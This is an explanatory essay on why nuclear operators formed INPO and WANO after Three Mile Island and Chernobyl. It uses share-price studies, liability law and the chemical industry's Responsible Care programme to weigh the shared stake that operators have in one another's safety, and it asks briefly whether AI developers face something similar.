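# Why nuclear operators founded WANO after Chernobyl, and whether AI developers have a similar shared stake

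## Background: nuclear operators, their regulators and two accidents

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a private association of the companies and state bodies that run the world's commercial nuclear power plants. They founded it in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, because an accident at one plant harms the operators of all the others. WANO (2026) still gave this reason in a statement for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, writing that an event at any one plant "affects the entire industry". Its members, some of them from states hostile to each other, send staff to inspect one another's plants and keep the findings confidential. Whether the companies that build the most capable AI models have a similar reason to care about each other's safety depends a good deal on what harm nuclear operators faced from each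 other's accidents.

### Operators, regulators and the IAEA

The operator of a nuclear plant is the company or state body that runs it. In the United States this is usually an electric utility; in the Soviet Union, ministries ran the plants. The operator trains the control-room staff, writes the procedures, maintains the equipment and has primary responsibility for safety. A regulator is a government body that licenses the operator, writes the rules and enforces them. The American regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which keeps at least two inspectors at every plant.

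Nuclear operators earn money, or meet production plans, by generating electricity, so a regulator needs enough independence and legal power to make them stop generating. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992) that the Soviet Union had no such regulator in 1986. Soviet authorities had approved the basic design of Chernobyl's reactor type even though it failed to meet many of the country's own design requirements.

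The IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, was not a world regulator in the 1980s and is not one now. It did not license power plants. Safeguards agreements gave its inspectors rights of entry, but only to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, not to check whether reactors were safe. The agency published safety standards and guides, which it could enforce only in projects it assisted, and it could send experts to look at a plant if the government invited them. States were otherwise free to ignore its advice. In September 1986, within months of Chernobyl, governments agreed to notify each other of accidents whose effects might cross a border, but they did not adopt a general treaty on the safety of power plants until the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994.

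### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when a fairly ordinary fault stopped the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control-room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They also had no instrument for the water level over the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure. That level looked high. Worried that the pressurizer would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

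The accident destroyed the reactor but released very little radioactive material. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the surrounding area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the site boundary was below 100 millirem, roughly what a person there gets from natural sources in a year. Several official and university studies found no detectable health effects.

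The staff were wrong to cut back the water, but they were working with a faulty valve and misleading instruments, which were failures of equipment and design. The industry as a whole had also failed to share its experience of the valve problem. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences review of what the industry learned from its accidents, notes that the same problem had occurred in eleven other instances.

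### Chernobyl and the RBMK reactor, 1986

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons to sustain the chain reaction, while ordinary water boils in tubes around the fuel and carries off the heat. Most Western reactors use water for both jobs, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing the neutrons, and losing water leaves less of it to absorb some of them. More steam can therefore increase the power, which makes still more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The RBMK's design documents gave the coefficient as negative, which was correct for fresh fuel, but calculations after the accident put it well above zero for a reactor in its normal refuelling cycle.

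No Western operator ran an RBMK. The Soviet Union developed the design from its reactors for making weapons plutonium and built it only on its own territory. Western utilities had mostly chosen water-moderated reactors and put them inside strong containment buildings. An RBMK had no such building around the whole reactor. The enclosure around its core could handle the steam from two burst fuel tubes at once. If more burst, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and rupture the remaining tubes.

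On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether the turbine, as it spun down without steam, could briefly keep cooling pumps running. The plan called for 700 megawatts of heat from the reactor, but power had dropped to 30, for reasons that remain unclear, and the staff could raise it only to 200. They changed the test on the spot and went ahead with almost all the control rods out of the core. When they shut off the turbine, four of the eight pumps slowed, more of the water turned to steam, and the reaction intensified. The emergency shutdown then probably made matters worse. Each rod had a length of graphite below its neutron-absorbing section, and a rod dropping from its highest position first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which raised the power there. Explosions wrecked the reactor within seconds. Over the next ten days, about 10^19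 becquerels of radioactivity escaped (one becquerel is one atomic decay per second), and much of it drifted across Europe. About thirty plant workers and firefighters died within months.

It took years to establish how much of this was the staff's fault, and the first official account was misleading. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident on rule violations in the control room. They also admitted some faults in the reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* listed the changes they planned, including more control rods and richer fuel. But the Soviet experts did not mention that the shutdown rods could add power. The IAEA's advisory group relied almost entirely on what the Soviet delegation gave it, found the account plausible, and published a report based on it.

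Six years later the group revised its view and shifted much of the blame from the staff to the reactor's design. Some of the supposed violations had not been violations. For instance, no rule had forbidden running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts, and the plant's chief engineer had authorised the staff to disconnect the emergency core cooling. The group still thought the staff had shown very bad judgement in changing the test without approval when the reactor was already far from its planned condition. It did not claim to know for certain what set off the surge.

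The parts of that second report that matter most for WANO's history concern other plants. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and promised to correct it, but did not. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had exposed related weaknesses, and the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. The Soviet industry, which the state owned outright, had failed in much the same way as dozens of separate American companies had with their relief valves, in that people at one plant had a warning that people at another needed.

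Western engineers were quick to point out that the RBMK was very different from their own reactors, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that nuclear professionals also repeated the Soviet line about human error. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the usual reaction to an accident abroad is to say that "we don't build our reactors that way" and don't operate them that way either. The engineers had a good case on the physics, since a Western light-water reactor could not have run away as Unit 4 did. The lessons about training and acting on early warnings did apply to Western plants. But if Western operators had a large stake in the safety of Soviet plants, most of it must have come from something other than a shared design.

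### INPO, the American forerunner

American operators already had their own safety body by then, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they had founded within months of the Three Mile Island accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which President Carter appointed and the mathematician John Kemeny chaired, mentioned the "recently created" institute in its October 1979 report. The commission argued for such a body on the grounds that a plant can meet every government regulation and still be unsafe. It wanted stricter regulation, and it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", to have plants independently evaluated, and to collect and circulate operating experience from all of them.

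The main study of INPO is by Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees sorted the commission's lessons under four headings, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences adopts in its own account and which explain fairly well what the operators thought they were repairing:

- **Management.** Many utility executives had treated a nuclear plant as one more power station, like a coal plant, and looked only at its output.
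- **Norms.** The rules were so many and so detailed that staff could take compliance with them for safety.
- **Learning from experience.** Companies regarded other companies' mishaps as a side issue, the relief valve being the obvious case.
- **Professionalism.** The people who ran the plants fell short of the standard that the work demanded.

None of these is easy for a government inspector to fix, and the NRC had traditionally left the management of plants to the companies. The operators looked instead to the US Navy, whose reactors had an outstanding safety record. INPO's first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had served under Hyman Rickover, the founder of the nuclear navy. The companies also acted out of self-interest, since each stood to lose from the next accident at another company's plant.

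The utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives make up its board. It cannot license or close a plant. Jeff Place, the executive vice president who deals with its member companies, described its work in an interview with Susan Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. About 300 employees and some 60 people on loan from the industry monitor plant data and carry out peer reviews, which are inspections by teams that include staff from other operators. If a team finds a large enough gap between a plant's practice and the industry's standards, it records an "area for improvement" and the causes, and INPO works with the plant until the gap closes. INPO also circulates reports on accidents and near misses, with recommendations, and accredits training programmes. Accreditation is the only part of its work that ties directly into NRC regulation. In its other work,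 INPO asks for more than the law requires. The NRC describes it as the industry's own "policing" group, and Place calls it a self-regulator.

Rees considers the result a surprising success and calls the method "communitarian regulation", in which operators answer to one another as members of a community, under pressure from their peers. But the study covers the United States, where all operators shared the same laws and the same regulator, which an international version would lack.

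### WANO in 2026

WANO is that international version. It has more than 125 members, who operate more than 460 civil power reactors. According to the IAEA's *Operators*, every organisation in the world that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. WANO holds a general meeting every two years, most recently in Tokyo at the end of September 2026. More than 400 people from 38 countries attended, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). The next meeting will be in Shanghai in 2028.

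WANO's London office handles governance and oversight, while its four regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, work with the plants. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, each centre has its own governing board and fills three seats on the main board, one of which goes automatically to the chief executive of the region's largest member. WANO's chairman, president and chief executive hold the remaining seats.

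The regions are only loosely geographic. The Atlanta centre, based at INPO's headquarters, covers plants in North America, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and some in China. Several utilities have left the Moscow centre for the Paris centre because of Russia's war in Ukraine. A fifth centre is being set up in Shanghai. According to WANO's *Shanghai Office*, it has 68 staff and is at the second of three stages of development. For now it is a branch of the London office.

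WANO is not a regulator and cannot grant or withdraw licences. The IAEA says it has no direct association with governments, though some of its members are state-owned, including Russia's Rosenergoatom and the China National Nuclear Corporation. WANO's *Our mission* rules out advocacy on behalf of the nuclear industry and advice to companies on which reactor to choose. Tom Mitchell, on stepping down as chairman, explained why WANO avoids advocacy in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*. He said that other organisations can speak for the industry, and that WANO does best when operators can have "really open, direct, conversations with each other". The members have debated a few times whether WANO should have a higher public profile, and so far they have kept it low.

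## The shared stake: what it is and what accidents have cost other operators

An operator has a stake in the safety of another company's plant if it would lose money, permission to operate or public trust after an accident there. Suppose the plant has a yearly accident probability *p*, and an accident would cost the first operator a sum *s*, the spillover loss. That operator's expected loss is *p* × *s* a year. A repair that lowers the probability by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × *s* a year to that operator, even if it contributes nothing to the repair. The strength of the shared stake depends largely on the size of *s*.

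### How the loss reaches other operators

Accidents affect other operators most directly through regulation. When an accident exposes a weakness, the regulator can order changes at every plant it licenses, including plants that have run well for years. Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, listed tighter safety rules and delays in certifying newly built plants among the consequences of that accident. Delays are expensive because a utility must keep paying interest on the money it borrowed to build a reactor, even while it isn't allowed to start it.

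Accidents can also lead utilities to cancel reactors they have ordered and write off what they have spent. Voters may turn against nuclear power, and a government may then close plants that its own regulator considers safe. Lenders and shareholders may demand a higher return from nuclear utilities, which hurts this industry more than most because most of a reactor's cost comes before it earns anything. A law may also oblige operators to pay part of the damages from each other's accidents. Apart from legal liability, these losses overlap, so adding them up separately would count some of them twice. For example, stricter rules make a reactor slower to build and therefore more expensive to finance, which is a reason to cancel it, and public opinion often leads regulators to tighten the rules.

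The danger of fallout crossing borders is separate from the stake that operators share. Rain brought radioactive material from Chernobyl down on the Austrian Alps, the Welsh mountains and parts of Sweden and Norway, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Austria therefore had good reason to care about Soviet reactors, even though it had no working nuclear power plant of its own. Washington's *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* describes how this kind of risk led governments, rather reluctantly, to treat reactor safety as an international concern. Chernobyl's fallout did no harm to American utilities' plants, but the accident still cost their shareholders money. Three Mile Island was also expensive for other operators, although it released very little radiation.

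The shared stake is ordinary self-interest rather than goodwill, and WANO's founders appealed to it openly. Engineers may also help colleagues at another plant out of professional solidarity, or because they don't want anyone to get hurt, but they would have those motives even if the spillover loss were zero.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 200 operators run the world's nuclear plants, and one of them has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The accident would cost that operator £2 billion and each of the others £50 million. A repair programme costing £2 million a year would halve the risk, to 1 in 2,000.

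The weak operator saves £2 billion ÷ 2,000, or £1 million a year. The programme costs twice that, so a company that looks only at its own accounts will not pay for it. Each of the other 199 operators saves £50 million ÷ 2,000, or £25,000 a year. This is a trivial sum for a power company, but together they save £4.975 million, which makes the programme worth almost £6 million a year to the industry. If the weak operator puts in £1 million, the others can cover the remaining £1 million at about £5,025 each, which is less than the £25,000 each of them saves.

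However, an operator gets its £25,000 whether it pays or not, so each has a reason to free ride, which means letting the others pay. If one of the 199 refuses, the others each pay only about £25 more and still come out well ahead. Every operator can reason this way. Contributors come out ahead as long as there are at least 41 of them, so up to 158 operators could refuse without making the programme fail. If more refuse, the remaining contributors pay more than they gain, and the programme fails even though it would have made every operator better off.

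The weak operator may also put off repairs that it would otherwise have paid for in full if it expects others to cover part of the cost. It may prefer that nobody find out how weak its plant is, and the other 199 will not help reduce a risk they don't know about. So besides a shared stake, the operators need a way to find weak plants and a way to get most of the industry to contribute, usually in staff time rather than cash.

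The result also depends on the assumed spillover loss of £50 million per operator. If the loss were £5 million, the other operators would together save less than £500,000 a year, and they would be right not to bother. They break even at about £10 million each, so it matters a great deal how much accidents have actually cost other operators.

### Share prices after three accidents

Nobody can look this up in a company's accounts. Financial economists estimate it from share prices, because the price of a utility's shares falls when investors expect it to lose money through stricter rules, delays or dearer loans. Their usual method is an event study, which Aktar (2005), in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*, sets out as an equation for the return *R* on the shares of firm *i* on day *t*:

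*R*<sub>it</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + β<sub>i</sub>*R*<sub>mt</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub>*D*<sub>t</sub> + η<sub>it</sub>

Here *R*<sub>mt</sub> is the return on the stock market, and β<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly the firm's shares usually move with it. The constant α<sub>i</sub> is the firm's normal return when the market is flat, and η<sub>it</sub> is random noise. *D*<sub>t</sub> is 1 on the days just after the accident and 0 on all others, so γ<sub>i</sub> is the part of the firm's daily return on those days that market movements don't explain. Adding up γ<sub>i</sub> over those days gives the firm's cumulative abnormal return.

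Bowen and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 83 American utilities after Three Mile Island. By Aktar's account, the utilities' shares had lost an average of 4% relative to the market after five weeks, and those with at least a fifth of their capacity in nuclear plants had lost 6.6%. Hill and Schneeweis, also writing in 1983, used monthly returns and found significant losses for 34 nuclear utilities but not for 30 non-nuclear ones. This comparison helps separate the accident's effect from the effects of interest rates and fuel prices, which would probably have affected both groups.

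Bowen and colleagues also separately examined utilities whose reactors came from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the one at Three Mile Island. These lost 6.9%, hardly more than heavily nuclear utilities in general. Investors seem to have taken the accident as bad news about nuclear power, not just about one manufacturer's reactors. The five-week figures need some caution, though. A later article, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, warns that adding up abnormal returns may mislead. Also, all 83 firms were reacting to the same news on the same days, so they amount to far fewer than 83 independent observations.

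Chernobyl is a better test of whether an accident anywhere affects operators everywhere, because no American utility owned a reactor of that type or had any connection with the Soviet ministry that ran it. Fields and Janjigian (1989), in *The effect of Chernobyl on electric-utility stock prices*, found significant stock losses for American utilities over the 20 days after the accident, with larger losses for firms that used nuclear power. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993) confirmed the fall in a sample of about 70 firms. In their sample, however, utilities with a small nuclear share lost the most, although one would expect those with a large share to lose more.

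Aktar suspected that earlier researchers had sorted the firms too crudely, and re-examined the question with 99 firms. Over the first three trading days, utilities with no nuclear plants lost almost nothing. Losses rose with nuclear capacity, to 2.6% for firms that got more than 40% of their power from it. But utilities with a reactor under construction lost 4.5%, and those already in difficulties with the NRC, or with a case pending before it or a state commission, lost 5.6%. Public Service Company of New Hampshire got only 10% of its power from nuclear plants, but its stock fell by 7.5%. It had put more than $1.3 billion into Seabrook 1, a new reactor whose start the owners had postponed because of problems with the evacuation plan. Americans were debating whether to shrink the evacuation zones around plants from ten miles to five, and Chernobyl strengthened the case against shrinking them.

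The worst losses therefore fell on the firms that a more cautious regulator could hurt most. Aktar also checked whether firms lost more if more people lived within ten miles of their plants, which might happen if investors feared an American Chernobyl or thought new rules would depend on the actual danger. Firms with more people nearby lost more after Three Mile Island, but not after Chernobyl. The evidence suggests that the spillover loss in 1986 came mainly through regulation and politics.

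Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012), in *The effect of the Japan 2011 disaster on nuclear and alternative energy stocks*, repeated the analysis for Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 knocked out cooling at several Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) reactors. Their model also allows for differences in firms' size and valuation. The results varied a lot between the four countries they covered. In Germany, where the government announced within three days that it would reconsider its nuclear policy, the two big nuclear utilities lost an average of 6.4% in a week. The American utilities' loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

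| Accident | Study | Firms | Period | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bowen and colleagues | 83 US utilities | Five weeks | −4.0% |
| | | Those at least 20% nuclear | Five weeks | −6.6% |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Aktar | 99 US utilities | Three days | −2.1% |
| | | 37 with no nuclear plants | Three days | −0.2% (not significant) |
| | | 27 building nuclear plants | Three days | −4.5% |
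| Fukushima, 2011 | Ferstl and colleagues | 8 Japanese nuclear utilities, without TEPCO | One week | −3.0% |
| | | 2 German nuclear utilities | One week | −6.4% (weakly significant) |
| | | 17 US nuclear utilities | One week | −3.2% (not significant) |

Losses of a few per cent would not ruin anyone, but they hit dozens of companies that had done nothing wrong. They also reflect guesses that investors made within days or weeks. Ferstl and colleagues found that prices in France, Germany and the United States recovered somewhat in the following month, though most of the recovery was not statistically significant.

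The evidence that accidents raise the cost of capital is more mixed. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, found that the extra interest lenders demand for risk rose for all American electric utilities after the accident, and much more for those with nuclear plants. Bowen and colleagues found a lasting rise in share risk, but Linke and Zumwalt (1980), in *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital*, found that nuclear utilities' betas barely changed. Neither Fields and Janjigian nor Aktar found a significant change in share risk after Chernobyl. So a foreign accident seems to have lowered the earnings investors expected from American utilities without making their shares look riskier.

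An accident at one company can benefit others in its industry. American petrol prices jumped after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, studied 25 other oil companies over the next fifteen trading days and concluded that investors saw the higher prices as good news for those companies. Electric utilities in 1979 had little to offset the loss, because most had a monopoly in their own territory and could not win customers from a neighbour in trouble. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they might gain as well as lose from a rival's accident.

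### Lost orders and lost consent

Accidents may also have led utilities to build fewer reactors, though this is harder to establish. In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, Csereklyei (2014) examined construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced them worldwide, while Three Mile Island had a lasting effect only in the United States.

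The working-paper version, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013), explains her method. For each country, she related the reactor capacity on which construction started each year to the previous year's starts, the previous year's energy consumption, and whether the country was still under the influence of an accident. Nobody knows how long such an influence lasts, so she tried every combination of durations for Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland. She ran 30,504 regressions per country and kept the combination that fitted best. When she combined the countries, Three Mile Island's worldwide effect was practically zero. Chernobyl's was clearly negative, but it ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005, and Japan showed no negative effect. In Belgium, Canada and Germany it lasted through the end of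 the data. Its duration had no discernible relation to the distance between a country's capital and Chernobyl, which is some evidence that fallout alone did not cause the spillover.

Csereklyei also estimates that without Chernobyl there would have been 82% more new capacity a year. The direction of this worldwide result is probably right, but its size deserves little weight. The 82% is a coefficient from an equation in logarithms, and a coefficient that large does not translate directly into a percentage. In at least half of the observations no construction started, so she had to add one megawatt to every figure before taking logarithms, and the estimate depends on that choice. She also picked the best-fitting durations and then tested them on the same data, which makes the effect look more certain than it is. She warns that some of the results for single countries are implausible, such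 as an effect of the Swiss accident on China.

A serious objection to blaming accidents for lost orders in the United States is that utilities were already cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. They cancelled 117 plants between 1972 and 1990, according to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry*. Cooper (2012), a critic of the industry's costs, reports in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* that by 1978 they had cancelled more capacity than they had completed. Demand for large power stations had grown by 6 or 7% a year in the 1960s but began to shrink after the oil crisis of 1973. Borrowing became expensive, and the last reactors cost ten times the first estimates. Csereklyei's working paper repeats a claim that utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders after Three Mile Island, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

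So the accident did not start the decline, though it may have made it worse. Cooper analysed 251 reactors, virtually all those that American utilities had planned or submitted to the regulator. Utilities were more likely to finish a reactor where demand was growing quickly, less likely under stricter safety rules, and even less likely after 1979. The drop after 1979 supports a spillover loss, but the variable used to measure it also captures anything else that changed at the time. The accident did not cause all of the stricter rules either, since regulators wrote and revised hundreds of them during the 1970s.

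This objection mostly doesn't apply to the share-price studies. Investors already knew about weak demand and rising costs on 27 March 1979, the day before the accident, so that day's prices reflected them. The accident was the new information in the following week.

Makarin and colleagues measure Chernobyl's effect differently, by the number of reactors operating in 34 countries. In their preliminary results, yearly growth in that number fell after 1986 by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country, and by 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies, which had most of the world's reactors. Part of this drop must come from orders that utilities cancelled, or never placed, before Chernobyl, because reactors take many years to build. Many of those that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered a decade before. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* likewise treats the accident as one factor among several,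 and GZERO Media (2026) points out that world nuclear capacity kept rising afterwards, only more slowly.

The loss of public consent is easier to see. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% after Chernobyl, and the share with a negative opinion rose from 32% to 44%, in survey figures that Makarin and colleagues cite. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, found that Swedish municipalities with more fallout voted more heavily for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Opposition to nuclear power also grew there, mainly among people who followed the local news closely, so in this case the fallout did add to the operators' losses by frightening voters.

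Italy went furthest, shutting down all four of its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987. The Italian operator lost its whole nuclear business after an accident at a foreign reactor it had nothing to do with. Sweden held a referendum after Three Mile Island and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but Csereklyei notes that about two thirds of the plants were still running that year. Germany decided on a complete phase-out after Fukushima. But most countries that had nuclear power or were planning it remained interested in it, according to a study reported by the news agency NucNet.

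Rival industries can make these losses worse, because an accident gives them an argument against every operator, including the careful ones. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil-fuel companies gave more money to American congressional campaigns after Chernobyl, and that the politicians who received it became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often. They did not speak more about other public safety issues, so a general concern for safety does not seem to explain the change.

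### The Price-Anderson Act

In the United States, part of the shared stake is a legal obligation. In the 1950s, as Cooper recounts, the companies that sold reactors told the federal government that they would not build any unless it shielded them from full liability for accidents. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the industry could owe to the public. A 1975 amendment added the provision that makes operators liable for each other's accidents.

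The act now works in two layers. The operator of each plant buys ordinary liability insurance, which since 2024 has covered $500 million per site. If an accident does more damage to the public than that, the owners of all the country's large power reactors must share the rest, whoever was at fault, up to a ceiling for each reactor. This payment, called a retrospective premium, is due only after an accident. The ceiling was $5 million per reactor in 1975. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, two years after Chernobyl, and later increases brought it to about $158 million in 2023, of which an owner has to pay at most about $25 million in any one year. With some 95 reactors in the scheme, the second layer comes to about $15 billion.

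A company with ten reactors could thus owe almost $1.6 billion for an accident at a plant it had no connection to. In the worked example's terms, the act sets a minimum value of *s* for any accident large enough to use up the second layer. If some other American plant had a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of such an accident, halving that risk would be worth $79,000 a year to the owner of a single reactor, before counting any loss from new rules or falling share prices.

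The act also weakens an operator's incentive to be careful, because the company that causes an accident pays the same amount per reactor beyond the first layer as every other company. Part of the loss therefore moves from the careless operator to the careful ones, which gives them more reason to monitor it. The careless operator would still lose its plant. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost more than $1 billion, according to Aktar, and the act did not cover this because the damage was to the plant and not to the public. The public's claims were small enough for ordinary insurance to pay, and reactor owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium. The insurers of the plants themselves have also taken INPO's ratings into account.

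Price-Anderson binds only American reactor owners, so it gave them no reason to care about a Soviet plant. But a government can also make operators share liability after an accident. On 13 April 2011, news came out that the Japanese government might cap what TEPCO owed for Fukushima and ask other utilities to cover some of the compensation. Ferstl and colleagues found that the shares of every Japanese nuclear utility they studied except TEPCO fell significantly that day.

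### The chemical industry after Bhopal

Chemical companies have also tried to deal jointly with the harm that one company's accident does to the others. In December 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on safety and pollution.

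Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, studied share prices in the American chemical industry. They found that an accident at one company lowered the value of others, and that this spillover loss shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care. They treat the industry's reputation as a shared resource that any one company can spoil for the rest, because outsiders find it hard to tell careful companies from careless ones and so judge all of them by the worst.

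Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members and non-members and found that the members had improved no faster. At that time the programme did not require outside inspections and had no real penalty for companies that ignored its codes. A company could sign up, enjoy the better reputation and leave the expensive work to others, like the operators in the worked example who keep their £5,025.

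Emissions data do not measure accidents, so members may have become safer in ways the data do not show. Still, the two studies together suggest that Responsible Care did more to reassure investors than to change what its members did. A company with a shared stake gains from reassurance as well as from safety, because either one reduces its expected loss, and reassurance usually costs less. Investors and the public can tell the two apart only if someone inspects the plants.

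## Why Western and Soviet-bloc operators founded WANO in 1989

WANO's founders agreed in Moscow in May 1989 to tell each other about mishaps, pool their operating data and visit each other's plants, but they did not start reviewing those plants until 1992. Even this modest agreement took three years to reach. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had ended earlier exchanges between American and Soviet nuclear experts, who had only just begun to talk again when Chernobyl exploded.

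### From Vienna to Moscow

Western and Soviet engineers met in large numbers at the IAEA's review of the accident in Vienna in August 1986. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986) reports that the audience took up two rooms, one of which followed the speeches on closed-circuit television. Walter Marshall, chairman of the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state-owned utility for England and Wales, attended for Britain. He and Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation, discussed a workshop on how control rooms present information to staff, a meeting on decontamination, and joint medical work. The meeting agreed on thirteen areas for further collaboration, including the training of plant operators.

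That autumn, Carl Walske, the president of an American nuclear trade association, reported in *Lessons of Chernobyl* that the American industry had invited the Soviets to join INPO, if the US government approved. INPO already had some foreign members. The operators instead founded a separate association, WANO, and American utilities take part in it through INPO.

The main decisions about WANO came before the Moscow meeting. Zack Pate, who ran INPO and later chaired WANO, dates the planning meeting in Paris to October 1987 in *Update on WANO* (2002). At the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), he recalled that top executives from 29 countries had come to Paris and that virtually all of them had committed to an international safety organisation. By the autumn of 1988, Marshall was chairing a steering group to write its charter, according to Mayer, Harper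 and Powell's *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Walter Charles Marshall* (2009). Four days before the Moscow meeting, a minister told the British Parliament that the association "has been formed" (Hansard, 1989).

The operators signed the charter on 15 May 1989 and elected Marshall chairman of the governing board. Nikolai Lukonin, the minister in charge of the Soviet plants, led the Soviet side. Marshall told the opening session that the utilities should have done this years earlier. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

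Sources differ slightly on how many took part. Pate gives 29 countries for Paris, while press reports from Moscow give 31. The Los Angeles Times wrote that nearly all of the 150 authorities operating plants in those countries had come to sign, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) reported that all of them had.

The members wanted to exchange information about reactor design and operation more quickly, build a shared database, and put the staff of different plants in direct contact. By signing the charter, they also agreed to give each other detailed reports of mishaps. This agreement addressed the failure to pass on warnings before both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but it did much less to get operators to pay for repairs at each other's plants.

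Three weeks later, on 6 June, Marshall signed a memorandum in Vienna with Hans Blix, the director general of the IAEA. According to a minister's summary in Hansard, WANO and the IAEA agreed to exchange technical reports and reviews of operating experience openly, and to take part in meetings that would benefit both.

The practical work built up gradually. In 1990 operators sent in performance data for 373 reactors, by Pate's figures. Visits between plants took longer to organise, at least at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, even though Fred Petersen, the president of the company that owned it, had attended the Moscow meeting. According to Lukowski's *Fort Calhoun Station* (2017), the plant received its first Soviet visitors in September 1991. Anatoly Kontsevoy, the director of WANO's Moscow centre, was one of them. He watched an INPO evaluation there because he was considering a similar system for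 the Soviet Union, which broke up three months later. In 1994 seven people from the Khmelnitsky plant in newly independent Ukraine spent ten days at Fort Calhoun, where the reactor and main components were much like their own.

### What Western operators wanted

Western operators had few engineering lessons to learn from the RBMK, which Marshall (1986) thought would probably not have been easy to license in the West. American regulators seemed to agree. By Walske's account, the NRC's staff had found no reason to change any regulation, and the commissioners had voted 4–0 in late spring to let a new plant, Catawba 2, run at full power. This does not fit perfectly with the share-price evidence, which suggests that investors expected the damage to come largely through regulation. But Walske also admitted that Chernobyl had complicated emergency planning for some utilities, which was the problem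 at Seabrook.

The losses appeared sooner in Europe. According to Blix (1986), in *The post-Chernobyl outlook for nuclear power*, Finland and the Netherlands were about to approve new nuclear plants in March 1986, but by June both governments had put off any decision on expansion. Austria seemed to have decided for good against opening the plant it had built and mothballed at Zwentendorf, and other governments faced demands to phase out nuclear power.

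Marshall quickly publicised the faults of the Soviet design, but he found that explanations had limited effect. At the end of his article, he described how people had reacted to statements about fallout that he considered correct. Experts alarmed the public by predicting some tens of extra cancer deaths over forty years. When Marshall compared the risk to smoking one or two cigarettes in a lifetime, it sounded so mild that people assumed he was wrong.

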